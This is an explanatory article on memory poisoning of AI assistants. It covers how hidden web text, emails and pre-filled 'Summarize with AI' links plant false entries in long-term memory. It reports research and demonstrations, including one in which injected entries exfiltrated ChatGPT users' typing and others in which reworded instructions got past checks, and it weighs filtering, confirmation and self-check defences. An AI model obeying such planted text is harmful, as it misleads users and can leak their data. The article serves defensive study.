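# Protecting an AI assistant's memory of its user: asking for confirmation, filtering and self-checks

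## How an assistant learns about its user, and how that record can be corrupted

A memory-based assistant is an AI assistant that stores information between conversations and uses it in later ones. The language model that writes its replies carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore attach a store, and software copies parts of it into the text the model receives in a new conversation. The user's profile is everything the assistant has stored or inferred about the user, which may include facts, preferences, contacts and standing instructions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post of June 2026, dates the first version of this feature in ChatGPT to April 2024. Anthropic's assistant Claude has a similar feature, which, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, keeps such things as the user's role and projects,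 the people and places in the user's life, and how the user likes to communicate.

A profile saves the user from repeating things. A vegetarian can mention their diet once and get suitable recipes months later. But a false or harmful entry in the profile can also steer the assistant long after it is stored. Security researchers call planting such an entry memory poisoning.

The three main defences are asking the user to confirm entries that do not fit the profile, filtering content before it reaches memory, and having the assistant check itself for signs that someone is deceiving it. What each defence can stop depends partly on when it operates between the assistant reading something and acting.

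### The path of one entry

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article for the security company Forcepoint, Faizan describes a hypothetical case in which a false claim about a travel agency gets from a web page to the user's screen. The user's profile lists their employer's travel portal as the place to book trips. When the user asks about travel disruption, the assistant opens a page of weather warnings. Near the bottom, the page includes text, hidden from human visitors, that falsely names ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings. Software converts the page to plain text before the model receives it, so the hidden lines look like the rest.

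A component then selects what seems worth keeping and writes it as a candidate entry. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, distinguish two arrangements. In one, the model that talks to the user also writes the memory, by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In the other, a separate memory manager reviews the conversation and decides what to keep. The manager may run after the conversation ends, in which case a check that runs only during the conversation can't inspect the entry.

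The memory write is the step where the assistant turns something it has read into a stored entry. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an update step that can commit a candidate entry, revise it, ignore it or quarantine it. But Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that systems typically have no step between deciding to store an entry and storing it.

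An entry's wording can also leave out its source. "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider" doesn't mention the web page it came from. A record of where an entry came from (the user, a document, a website or the assistant's own inference) is called its provenance, and Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking it in current systems. Part of the problem arises before the entry is saved, because the model receives the user's words, web pages and old memories as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which source supplied which statement.

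A month later the user's flight falls through, and the user asks what to do. The assistant retrieves entries that bear on flights and bookings, places them in front of the model next to the question, and recommends ABC Travel Support. Pulipaka and colleagues write the two halves of this path as formulas:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first formula, M is the existing store, U is what the assistant processes in the first conversation (the request and any document that comes with it), and W is the writing step, so M′ is the old store plus what the assistant has just written. In the second, U′ is the later request, R is the retrieval step, G is the model and y is its reply. The web page is part of U and is not in the second formula, so it can affect y only through M′.

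A planted claim can drop out at any of these steps. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 155 sequences of everyday tasks, such as banking and travel, and ran them on five memory systems. In the basic test, they added one piece of planted text to something the assistant read during the first task. Two of the systems, A-MEM and Graphiti, stored some or all of the text in at least about 98% of runs. A-MEM then retrieved it in 90% of later tasks, but Graphiti in only 33%. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the full text was stored, but retrieval returned short extracted facts that left it out. Even when the planted text was retrieved, the assistant followed it less than a quarter of the time on every system.

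### Explicit entries, inferred preferences and summaries

A user creates an explicit entry by asking for it, as in "remember that I book through the company portal". OpenAI's saved memories began this way. The assistant can also infer a preference from a passing remark. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentions liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Finally, the assistant can condense many conversations into a summary. ChatGPT now produces such summaries in the background, without being asked to remember anything.

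Each kind gives a false claim its own way in. Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which assistants write long-term memory:

- an explicit instruction in the text the assistant is handling, which it carries out as written;
- a standing policy in the developer's instructions, such as to save whatever seems relevant;
- compaction, in which the assistant condenses a long history to save space;
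- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The page in the travel example could therefore ask the assistant to remember the agency, or state as fact that travellers use it for emergencies. A filter that looks for commands could catch the request but not the statement. Routine saving is enough to move such content into long-term memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports tests of an assistant that reads social content in the background, in which material already in its short-term state moved into long-term memory without any instruction to keep it.

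Users can usually read and delete explicit entries in a list, but a summary is harder to audit. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary does not necessarily include every detail or source that memory can draw on. A claim about a travel agency might therefore affect an answer without appearing in the summary.

### Why a false entry outlasts its conversation

The simplest reason a planted entry persists is that it is stored separately from the conversation it came from. OpenAI keeps saved memories apart from chat history, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory created from it. Anthropic's current system works the same way. A user who becomes suspicious of the weather page and deletes the whole conversation still has ABC Travel Support in the profile.

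The delay also makes the attack harder to detect, because the assistant has done nothing harmful when it reads the page, and the page is gone by the time it recommends the agency. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) states that detection limited to a single turn of conversation cannot observe both the start and the end of the attack.

One entry can also lead to others. If the user takes the advice and books, the assistant may store a new, accurate entry saying that the user booked through ABC Travel Support in June. Deleting the original claim leaves this entry in place. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry is retrieved again, from propagation, where a later copy or rewrite is retrieved. With A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained planted text involved a copy, usually together with the original. Cleaning a profile therefore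 also requires finding the entries that came from the original.

A long history of honest conversation gives some protection against planted text, but how much depends heavily on the product. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of honest conversation, planted text had to compete for retrieval and was less effective. It no longer affected any later task on a system called Letta, but on Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

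### Who might do the corrupting

Most research concerns outside attackers who write a page, email or document that the assistant will read. They usually use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in that content which the assistant mistakes for its user's wishes. Such an attacker needs little access. In the setting that Pulipaka and colleagues study, the attacker cannot see the profile, does not know the model's internal settings and takes no part in the later conversation. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single crafted email can plant an entry that lies dormant until the user brings up a sensitive subject such as money.

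Other manipulators get the user to submit the text. Microsoft (2026) has found companies attempting this with real products, and describes links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in and prompts that people paste without reading closely. This matters for defences because the text, unlike a hidden line on a web page, arrives in the user's own message box, so a provenance record would probably list the user as the source. Memory imports raise the same difficulty. Anthropic lets people paste in what another assistant had stored about them, and Claude extracts entries that the user can then review.

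A colleague at an unlocked laptop, or a relative who shares a tablet, can also tell the assistant that the user now books through ABC Travel Support. On Claude, a change made by chat applies from the next conversation. Dash and colleagues exclude this attacker from their study, along with anyone else who can act as the user. The nearest evidence comes from MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries typed into the normal interface. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that more than 95% of entries were stored and more than 70% of attacks succeeded, but that later researchers considered the test conditions idealised. A confirmation request does little to stop someone who is using the user's device, because that person can answer it.

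Finally, the user can corrupt the record without any attacker. People misremember, joke, and ask questions on behalf of friends. They also say things that later stop being true. OpenAI describes an assistant that keeps suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home. A user might even store a falsehood on purpose, for example by claiming that a manager has approved an agency outside company policy. The assistant could ask about any of these, but it is likely to get a useful answer only about outdated entries and honest mistakes.

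### Where the three defences sit

A pre-storage filter accepts, blocks or sets aside content before it reaches memory, as a spam filter does with email. It can screen the page when the assistant reads it, or the candidate entry after extraction. Faizan proposes a filter of the second kind that adds up risk points: 30 for wording meant to govern future behaviour, 30 for a contact the organisation has never dealt with, 40 for a contradiction with an existing entry and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payments. The claim about ABC Travel Support would probably collect points for the first three. Faizan doesn't measure how well the scheme performs, and a claim that reads like ordinary company information would collect fewer points. Filters require no effort from the user, but the user may never learn that a filter discarded something true.

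In a confirmation request, the assistant asks the user about an entry before storing it or acting on it. It usually does so when an input conflicts with the profile or would be unusual for this user. In the travel example, the assistant would notice that the portal and the agency cannot both be the official provider, and ask which is right. Faizan's scheme also does this, and holds a conflicting entry until the user decides. Asking helps most when the conflict has an innocent cause. If an employee's company really has changed agencies, the new information contradicts the profile just as the attacker's page does. A filter has little to tell the two cases apart by, but the employee can easily say which is right. A request holds back the write until the user answers, whereas a notice, such as the one Claude shows when it saves a sensitive topic for users who have allowed that, lets the user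 undo the write afterwards. The assistant can also ask fewer questions by waiting until just before it books or pays, but a false entry then stays in the profile in the meantime.

In a self-check, the assistant, or a part of it, examines its own inputs, memories or reasoning for signs of deception. It can do this while it reads, but a self-check is more useful later, such as at retrieval, when the assistant can compare the old entry with the new request and judge whether the entry should influence the answer. Chen and colleagues separate permission to store a piece of information from permission to let it influence a later decision, which they call activation authority. An assistant might reasonably remember that a web page recommended ABC Travel Support and still refuse to send the agency a card number on that basis. To make that judgement, it needs to know where the entry came from, and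 many systems have already lost that information. Text persuasive enough to mislead the assistant may also mislead its self-check, particularly if the same model does both jobs.

### How researchers measure success and cost

The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted entry is stored in memory. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. Two other metrics show whether a defence disrupts normal use. The false alarm rate is the share of honest items that the defence blocks, drops or queries, and accuracy on ordinary tasks is the share of normal work the assistant completes correctly.

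An invented example shows how these measures relate. An attacker tries 200 times to plant the claim about the travel agency. The assistant stores the claim 120 times and later recommends the agency 50 times, so injection success is 60% and attack success is 25%. After a developer adds a filter, the assistant stores the claim 30 times and recommends the agency 12 times, which lowers injection success to 15% and attack success to 6%. The filter also blocks 40 of 1,000 honest items, a false alarm rate of 4%. Because the assistant now sometimes lacks a fact it needs, it completes 228 of 300 ordinary tasks instead of 240, and accuracy drops from 80% to 76%. A filter that blocked everything would reduce injection success to 0%, but it would also block every honest item.

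Published figures need some care, since researchers use the same words for different things.

| What happens | Yang and colleagues | Pulipaka and colleagues | Dash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted entry enters memory | Insertion success rate (a fragment counts) | Injection rate (the meaning must match) | Attack success rate |
| The entry comes back in a later session | Retrieval success rate | Retrieval rate | No separate figure |
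| The assistant acts on it in a later session | Behavioural reach | Adversarial usage rate | Retrieval success rate (stored entries only) |
| The assistant obeys at once, in the first session | Attack success rate | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The reported percentages also have different denominators. Dash and colleagues tested an assistant called HERMES with explicit commands hidden in outside content. It stored 42.67% of the commands, and 86.33% of the stored entries later changed its behaviour. About 37% of all attempts therefore changed its behaviour, and only this figure is an attack success rate as defined above.

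Each of these rates was also measured with a particular attack. Yang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, using feedback on how each memory system had handled earlier versions. On Letta, with no defence in place, this raised the share of later tasks affected from 15% to 46%. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows which defence is in use revises the attack in a similar way to get past it. A low success rate for fixed text is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would work against such an attacker.

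## What has been observed in products people use

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

The best evidence of attempts to manipulate assistants' memory outside research comes from Microsoft, whose security team spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. In February 2026 the team reported 50 distinct prompts meant to make an assistant remember a company. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Each link fills in a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of advertising copy.

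All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It traced the practice to freely available tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

These are attempts, and the figures don't show how many worked. Microsoft counted distinct prompts and did not report how many people clicked, how many entries an assistant stored or how many recommendations changed. It did show that the method can work, in a demonstration where one click put an invented website into an assistant's memory as a trusted source. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The links may have become less effective on ChatGPT before Microsoft began counting. According to the security company Tenable's advisory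 *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI added protections against prompts that submit themselves, and every user had them by 30 April 2025. If those protections still work, a person who follows such a link has to send the prompt by hand and can read it first.

The sample probably also overrepresents clumsy attempts. Every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft advises security teams to search for the same phrases. A link containing a falsehood in ordinary prose would be harder to find with such a search.

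A pre-storage filter that looks for commands should catch most of these prompts, as long as it also checks text in the user's own message box. Asking for confirmation only when a new entry conflicts with the user's profile would work less well, because few people have told their assistant which website to trust for cryptocurrency news, so an entry naming one contradicts nothing. Asking before every write would at least reach users who only wanted a summary and have reason to be surprised by the question, though people often approve such requests without reading them.

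### Demonstrations by security researchers

Researchers had shown well before this that outside content could write to an assistant's memory. Security researcher Johann Rehberger did so in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained the feature. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the three routes he tried: a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image both worked. He could create dozens of false entries at once and delete all the real ones.

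Rehberger's attack through a web page failed at first. He suspected that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory tool once web content entered the conversation, a fixed rule that no rewording could have got around. Further tests ruled this out, because some reworded instructions did get through, though unreliably. He then guessed that a second model was checking the text for instructions. If so, this was an early defence that relied on a model's judgement, and an attacker could sometimes beat it by repeatedly rewording the instructions.

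Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024. The company closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. In June he sent a more serious demonstration, in which a planted entry made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, in that conversation and all later ones, to an outside server. OpenAI released a fix in September. But as Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix only closed the route by which the data left, so websites and documents could still write memories.

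Other products and later versions had similar weaknesses. ChatGPT later began passing web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers got SearchGPT to repeat instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. Separating the two models therefore helps only if ChatGPT also treats SearchGPT's output as untrusted. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and its advisory lists no fix. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger also planted lasting entries in the memory of Google's assistant Gemini. He got around measures meant to stop Gemini from using sensitive tools while it handles emails and shared documents. In April 2026, in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*,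 Cisco researcher Idan Habler discussed a compromise of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which planted content reached the tool's memory and other trusted instructions. That weakness has since been fixed.

A demonstration shows that a product was vulnerable on the day of the test, but not how often attacks succeed. Rehberger's web page attacks worked only a few times. His recommendations are more useful for comparing defences. He proposed that assistants stop using tools automatically once outside content has entered a conversation, that they ask the user before deleting all memories, and that developers limit how many entries one action can create. The limits on tool use and new entries are fixed rules, so they don't depend on anyone recognising a deception. However, the limit on tool use would also block some legitimate writes to memory, such as saving a booking reference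 from an email.

### Most memory writes happen without a request

Rehberger advised users to watch for the "Memory updated" message, which ChatGPT displayed when it saved something, and to check what had changed. This works best if unexpected memory writes are rare, but Zaman and Hoque (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that they are normal.

Zaman and Hoque studied 7,051 memory updates from the complete ChatGPT histories of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated them in February 2026. For each update, software searched the user's preceding message for a command such as "remember this" or "save to memory", in several languages and allowing for some misspellings. It found one in 4.64% of cases, and Zaman and Hoque classed the other 95.36% as automatic. The true share of automatic updates may be somewhat lower, because the method would miss a user who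 asked in unusual words or a few messages earlier. But *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier study of ChatGPT that found a similar share, 96%.

If about 19 in 20 writes happen without a command, an unexpected "Memory updated" notice is poor evidence of an attack, because the entry is almost always legitimate. To find a planted entry, the user has to open every notice and read what was saved, which is hard to keep doing when something is so rarely wrong. The notice also doesn't always appear when a memory is saved, as Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests. Their logs don't record whether donors saw or opened the notices, so we can't tell from them how many people would have caught a false entry.

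The same figures give more support to asking users for confirmation. If ChatGPT had asked before each of the 7,051 updates, the average user in this group would have answered about nine questions over the whole recorded history. That is a small burden if the questions are clear.

Some of the stored entries were misleading even though no attacker was involved. When users asked about passing symptoms, ChatGPT recorded the symptoms as lasting traits, for example by noting that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A self-check that looks for deception would not flag this entry, because the user did mention a cough.

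All of these updates come from ChatGPT's older memory feature. OpenAI says that the original feature wrote memories only during a chat, and that a background process for assembling memory first appeared in April 2025. Notifying the user in the conversation is harder when the system writes a memory after the conversation has ended.

### What users can see and delete

If people can't be expected to catch a false entry as it is written, they need to be able to find and remove it later. Jarin and colleagues tested this in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. Software then disclosed the details during ordinary tasks, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

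The researchers next deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place, then checked for each detail in three ways. They read the assistant's memory page, if it had one, asked what the assistant remembered about them, and finally asked about every detail by name. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared in any of the three checks. In a separate test, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

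They also repeated the experiment with the simulated user pasting in a text, such as an email, that contained the details along with phrases like "remember this". The user asked for a summary or rewrite of the text and did not want to store anything.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details stored after ordinary conversation | 80.7% | 33.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Details shown on the memory page | 39.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.3% |
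| Details stored after pasted text with "remember" phrases | 84.3% | 44.6% | 65.1% | 47.0% |
| Answers that disclosed the detail asked about, with saved memory kept | 35.0% | 10.3% | 24.8% | 10.1% |
| Answers that disclosed the detail asked about, after full deletion | 26.7% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 0.6% |

The last two rows are for accounts trained through ordinary conversation. Their figures are lower than the storage figures because they count individual answers, whereas a detail counted as stored if it appeared just once.

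Claude's memory page came closest to being complete. ChatGPT's page showed about half of what ChatGPT had stored, and Gemini and Copilot showed none of what they had stored. OpenAI suggests that users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, but this general question revealed only 31.3% of the details on ChatGPT and 6.0% on Claude. Someone who suspects a planted entry about ABC Travel Support would do better to ask specifically which travel agency the assistant has on record, though an answer that doesn't mention ABC wouldn't prove that the entry is absent.

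Deletion worked well on Gemini and Claude. On ChatGPT it reduced disclosure by only about a quarter. Some of what ChatGPT still disclosed was quite specific, including a bowel disease and the approval of a work visa, so lucky guesses can't explain all of it. On Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after ordinary conversation but cut disclosure from 33.3% to 1.9% after pasted text. Timing may be part of the problem, since OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to take effect and doesn't guarantee that 48 hours is enough. Users who remove a false entry can't assume that it will stop influencing answers the same day.

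The pasted text is the closest this audit comes to testing pre-storage filters in real products. Storage rose on all four assistants in the table, by 25 percentage points on Copilot and 16 on Claude, although an assistant that reliably distinguished a document from its user's own instructions would have ignored the word "remember" in the text. Replika was the exception in the main test, where the published averages imply that storage fell from about 59% to 47%. In a small preliminary comparison using 12 details, most assistants stored more from the pasted text than when the user directly asked them to remember each detail.

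There are two reasons not to read these increases as attack success rates. First, the pasted texts differed from the ordinary conversations in length and layout as well as in the added phrases, so the phrases may not account for the whole rise. Second, the details were true of the account holder, so the audit did not test whether the assistants would accept a stranger's false claim, and a good filter might treat such a claim differently.

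The assistants filtered by subject. When the pasted text contained identifiers such as phone numbers or legal names, they acknowledged saving them in 30% of attempts on average, compared with 74.4% on ChatGPT, 75.6% on Copilot and 82.3% on Gemini across all kinds of detail. Such filtering protects privacy but would do little against memory poisoning. The claim that ABC Travel Support handles emergency bookings contains nothing sensitive, so such a filter would probably let it through.

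The ChatGPT results may also mix two memory systems. OpenAI introduced its current one in June 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States and planned to extend it to free accounts over the following weeks. The audit took place during those weeks.

### What the products now do at a memory write

As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT describes controls that mostly apply after a memory is saved, and it mentions no notice or question beforehand. The user can correct the memory summary, and a "Sources" panel may appear under a reply to show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it. In the travel example, that panel could help a suspicious user find the planted entry, although OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. To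 remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from and any other copy in the summary, files or connected apps.

A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't create or update memories, so it is a sensible place to open an untrusted document. It only protects people who think to use it beforehand, and if they later save the chat, ChatGPT may use it for memory.

The current system also handles conflicting information differently. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's explanation from June 2026 that the older list could hold contradictory entries, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The background process is supposed to keep such information up to date automatically. This saves users work when their lives change, but it may also remove the contradictions that would trigger a question in the design TechRadar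 describes, which Forcepoint proposed. Users who prefer separate entries can switch back to the older system.

In February 2026, Microsoft described its protections for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. It says it blocks known patterns of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content and monitors for new kinds of attack. Users can view saved memories, remove them one at a time or turn the feature off. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the filter misses an attack or blocks legitimate content, and it doesn't mention asking users before saving a memory. Jarin and colleagues found an empty memory page when they tested free Copilot accounts, but this may not apply to the workplace version.

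According to Anthropic's current help pages, Claude shows a notice when it saves sensitive topics to memory, so a planted travel agency would again trigger no notice. In the June and July tests, Claude also refused to save sensitive details from pasted text more often than the other assistants.

In those tests, Gemini was the most permissive about saving memories and among the best at deleting them. It was also the only one of the five that sent emails without further help from the user. When the researchers tested this with prompts designed to draw out stored details, 31.9% of the attempts disclosed the detail to the recipient. The experiment concerned privacy, but it also shows that a stored entry can affect an action outside the conversation. A confirmation request just before sending could have stopped the email.

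### Why nobody knows how common the attacks are

A successful attack on memory looks like ordinary advice. If an assistant recommends ABC Travel Support and the agency answers the phone, the user has no reason to complain, so the company that runs the assistant receives no complaint to investigate. Known cases therefore come from researchers who planted the entry themselves or from searches, like Microsoft's, for suspicious wording, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

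Microsoft also did not publish how many links it examined to find its 50 prompts, so the share of links containing such prompts can't be calculated. The email traffic it reviewed leaves out links that people see only on websites. An assistant's developer could in principle count how many stored entries came from outside content, but many systems don't record where each entry came from.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, thinks attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from researchers (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). This fits with Microsoft's findings, since the companies it caught were promoting themselves, not stealing. His view is more convincing for theft than for promotion, because victims of a fraudulent payment tend to notice the missing money, and some of those cases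 would eventually be traced back to the assistant. A slightly biased choice of invoicing software could go unnoticed for years.

Outside researchers may find the question harder to answer in future. Zaman and Hoque could count memory updates because the files that ChatGPT users downloaded in February 2026 included them. By September, as far as they could tell, the downloads no longer included these updates.

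## Reasoning about when to accept, ask or block

Nobody knows how common attacks on memory are, but an assistant still has to accept each candidate entry, block it or ask the user about it. A developer can choose between these by estimating how much harm or inconvenience each would cause on average, including when it is the wrong choice. Interface designers have reasoned this way for decades. In a set of slides, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who argued that software acting under uncertainty should balance the expected benefits and drawbacks of each action. Horvitz tried this out in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting. Microsoft's account, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, adds that LookOut decided when to open a dialog with the user.

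### What each choice costs

The comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the probability that an attacker planted the item;
- L, the loss if a planted item gets into memory;
- B, the loss if the assistant blocks an honest item;
- A, the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention;
- r, the probability that the user, when asked, rejects a planted item;
- e, the probability that the user, when asked, rejects an honest item.

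The expected costs are:

accept: pL

block: (1 − p)B

ask: A + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)eB

Accepting an item does harm only if the item was planted, and blocking it does harm only if it is genuine. Asking the user always does some harm, A, and the user can still accept a planted item or block a genuine one.

Asking beats accepting when A + (1 − p)eB < prL. In words, the attacks the user stops must be worth more than the question plus the honest entries the user throws away. Asking beats blocking when A + p(1 − r)L < (1 − p)(1 − e)B, so the honest entries the user rescues must be worth more than the question plus the attacks the user lets in. Solving both conditions for p gives the range in which asking is the cheapest choice:

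(A + eB) / (rL + eB) < p < ((1 − e)B − A) / ((1 − r)L + (1 − e)B)

Below this range the assistant should accept without asking, and above it the assistant should block without asking. Questions are for items of middling suspicion. The range exists only if

A < (r − e) × LB / (L + B)

The term r − e measures how well the user tells planted items from honest ones. It is zero for a user who approves everything (r and e are both 0) and for one who rejects everything (both are 1). Asking such a user is never the choice with the lowest expected loss, even if the question is no burden.

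### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose attackers planted 1 in every 1,000 candidate entries, and a detector flags 90% of the planted entries and 3% of the legitimate ones. Of 100,000 entries, 100 are planted, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 2,997 of the 99,900 legitimate entries. So only 90 of the 3,087 flagged entries, about 2.9%, are planted.

Let L be 100, B 2, A 0.5 and e 0.05, so that a false entry does 50 times as much harm as the loss of an honest one. For a flagged entry, the expected harm is 2.9 from accepting and 1.94 from blocking. If users reject half of the planted entries they are asked about, the expected harm from asking is about 2.05, slightly more than from blocking. If they reject 80%, it falls to 1.18, and asking is clearly the best choice. Asking and blocking are equally good when users reject about 54%, so a modest difference in users'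 judgement can change which policy a developer should build. Only studies of real users can show what the rejection rate is.

The detector misses 10 planted entries, which leaves about 1 in 10,000 among the entries it doesn't flag. Accepting an unflagged entry does about 0.01 of harm on average, while asking about it does 0.6. With these numbers, an assistant that asked about everything would do its user more harm than the attackers do, since 100,000 questions do 50,000 of harm and the 100 planted entries could do at most 10,000. But with r at 0.8, asking about every entry does less harm than accepting every entry once L, the harm from a false entry, exceeds about 750. An assistant that rarely writes to memory and handles its user's bank payments might reasonably ask each time.

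### How rare attacks change the answer

In the example, 1 entry in 1,000 is planted. The next table uses the same detector and costs and changes only that share, called the base rate. The last four columns give the expected cost per flagged entry.

| Planted, of all entries | Planted, of flagged entries | Accept | Block | Ask, r = 0.5 | Ask, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 1.99 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
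| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.92 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 1.18 |
| 1 in 100 | 23.3% | 23.26 | 1.53 | 12.20 | 5.23 |

The assistant should ignore the detector and accept the entry if attacks are very rare, and block the entry without asking the user if they are common. A developer who doesn't know the base rate of attacks can't tell which action is right, however carefully they have measured the detector's accuracy.

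Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same problem for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would then ignore them.

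That expectation matters for confirmation requests because the formulas treat r as fixed, and it probably isn't. In the worked example, the user sees about 33 honest entries for each planted one, so approving without reading is right 97% of the time, and people can learn that quickly. Axelsson mentions old security lore that a burglar should tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. He had no experiments on how computer operators respond to false alarms, so he relied on research from places such as power stations and paper mills.

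A developer who wants flags to be more reliable should usually reduce false alarms before missed attacks. If the detector in the example caught all the planted entries instead of 90%, the planted share of flagged entries would rise only from 2.9% to 3.2%. Cutting the share of honest entries it wrongly flags from 3% to 0.3% would raise that figure to 23%. Blocking would then be the best choice, so better detection can remove the need to ask. Real false alarm rates vary with the design and with what the assistant is used for, and *The Price of Safety* (2026) measures the drawbacks of such defences in ordinary use.

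### What spam filters can teach

A pre-storage filter does much the same job as a spam filter, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a filter that used a message's words, telltale phrases and facts such as the sender's type of domain to estimate the probability that it was junk. The filter classified a message as junk only if that probability exceeded 99.9%, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an unwanted one.

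By the formulas above, a 99.9% threshold makes sense if blocking an honest message is 999 times as bad as letting a junk one through. For memory, letting a bad entry through may be the worse error. A junk email wastes a few seconds, but a false entry about a travel agency can lead to a payment months later. In the worked example, blocking does less expected harm than accepting once p exceeds about 2%. A developer who used a spam filter's 99.9% threshold would let in nearly every planted entry.

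Sahami and colleagues trained one filter on 2,593 messages that a single user had received over a year, and tested it on that user's next week of mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. None of those three mattered much. Two were news stories about the search engine industry, and the third was junk mail that someone had forwarded with a comment. But a fifth of this user's mail was junk. If only 1 message in 1,000 had been junk, roughly 19 of every 20 messages flagged by a filter with the same error rates would have been legitimate.

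Their work also supports keeping provenance. In another test, a filter that used only the words of a message caught 94.3% of junk and kept 93.4% of legitimate mail. When the researchers added phrases and about 20 other features, including the sender's domain and whether the message came through a mailing list, it caught 98.3% of junk and kept all the legitimate mail. Most of the improvement came from the other features rather than the phrases, though the test set had only 251 messages. Many assistants discard the equivalent information before they store anything.

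Spammers adapted by adding innocent words to their messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested this on filters trained with half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A sender could get half of the blocked spam past either of two common kinds of filter by adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words. A sender who could also test messages on the filter needed about 30 words. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them.

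This kind of padding should work less well against a filter that checks the candidate entry, because extraction discards most of the surrounding page. For example, the filter receives "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider" on its own. The attacker can still reword that sentence until it sounds like routine company information. Attackers may also find it easier than spammers did to test different versions, because anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant, and a filter shared by all users behaves the same on the attacker's account.

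The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often, so that it stops treating words spammers overuse as signs of legitimate email. In a preliminary experiment, this restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. But retraining depends on people recognising and reporting spam. Hardly anyone would report a planted memory, so the developer of a memory filter would have few new examples to train on.

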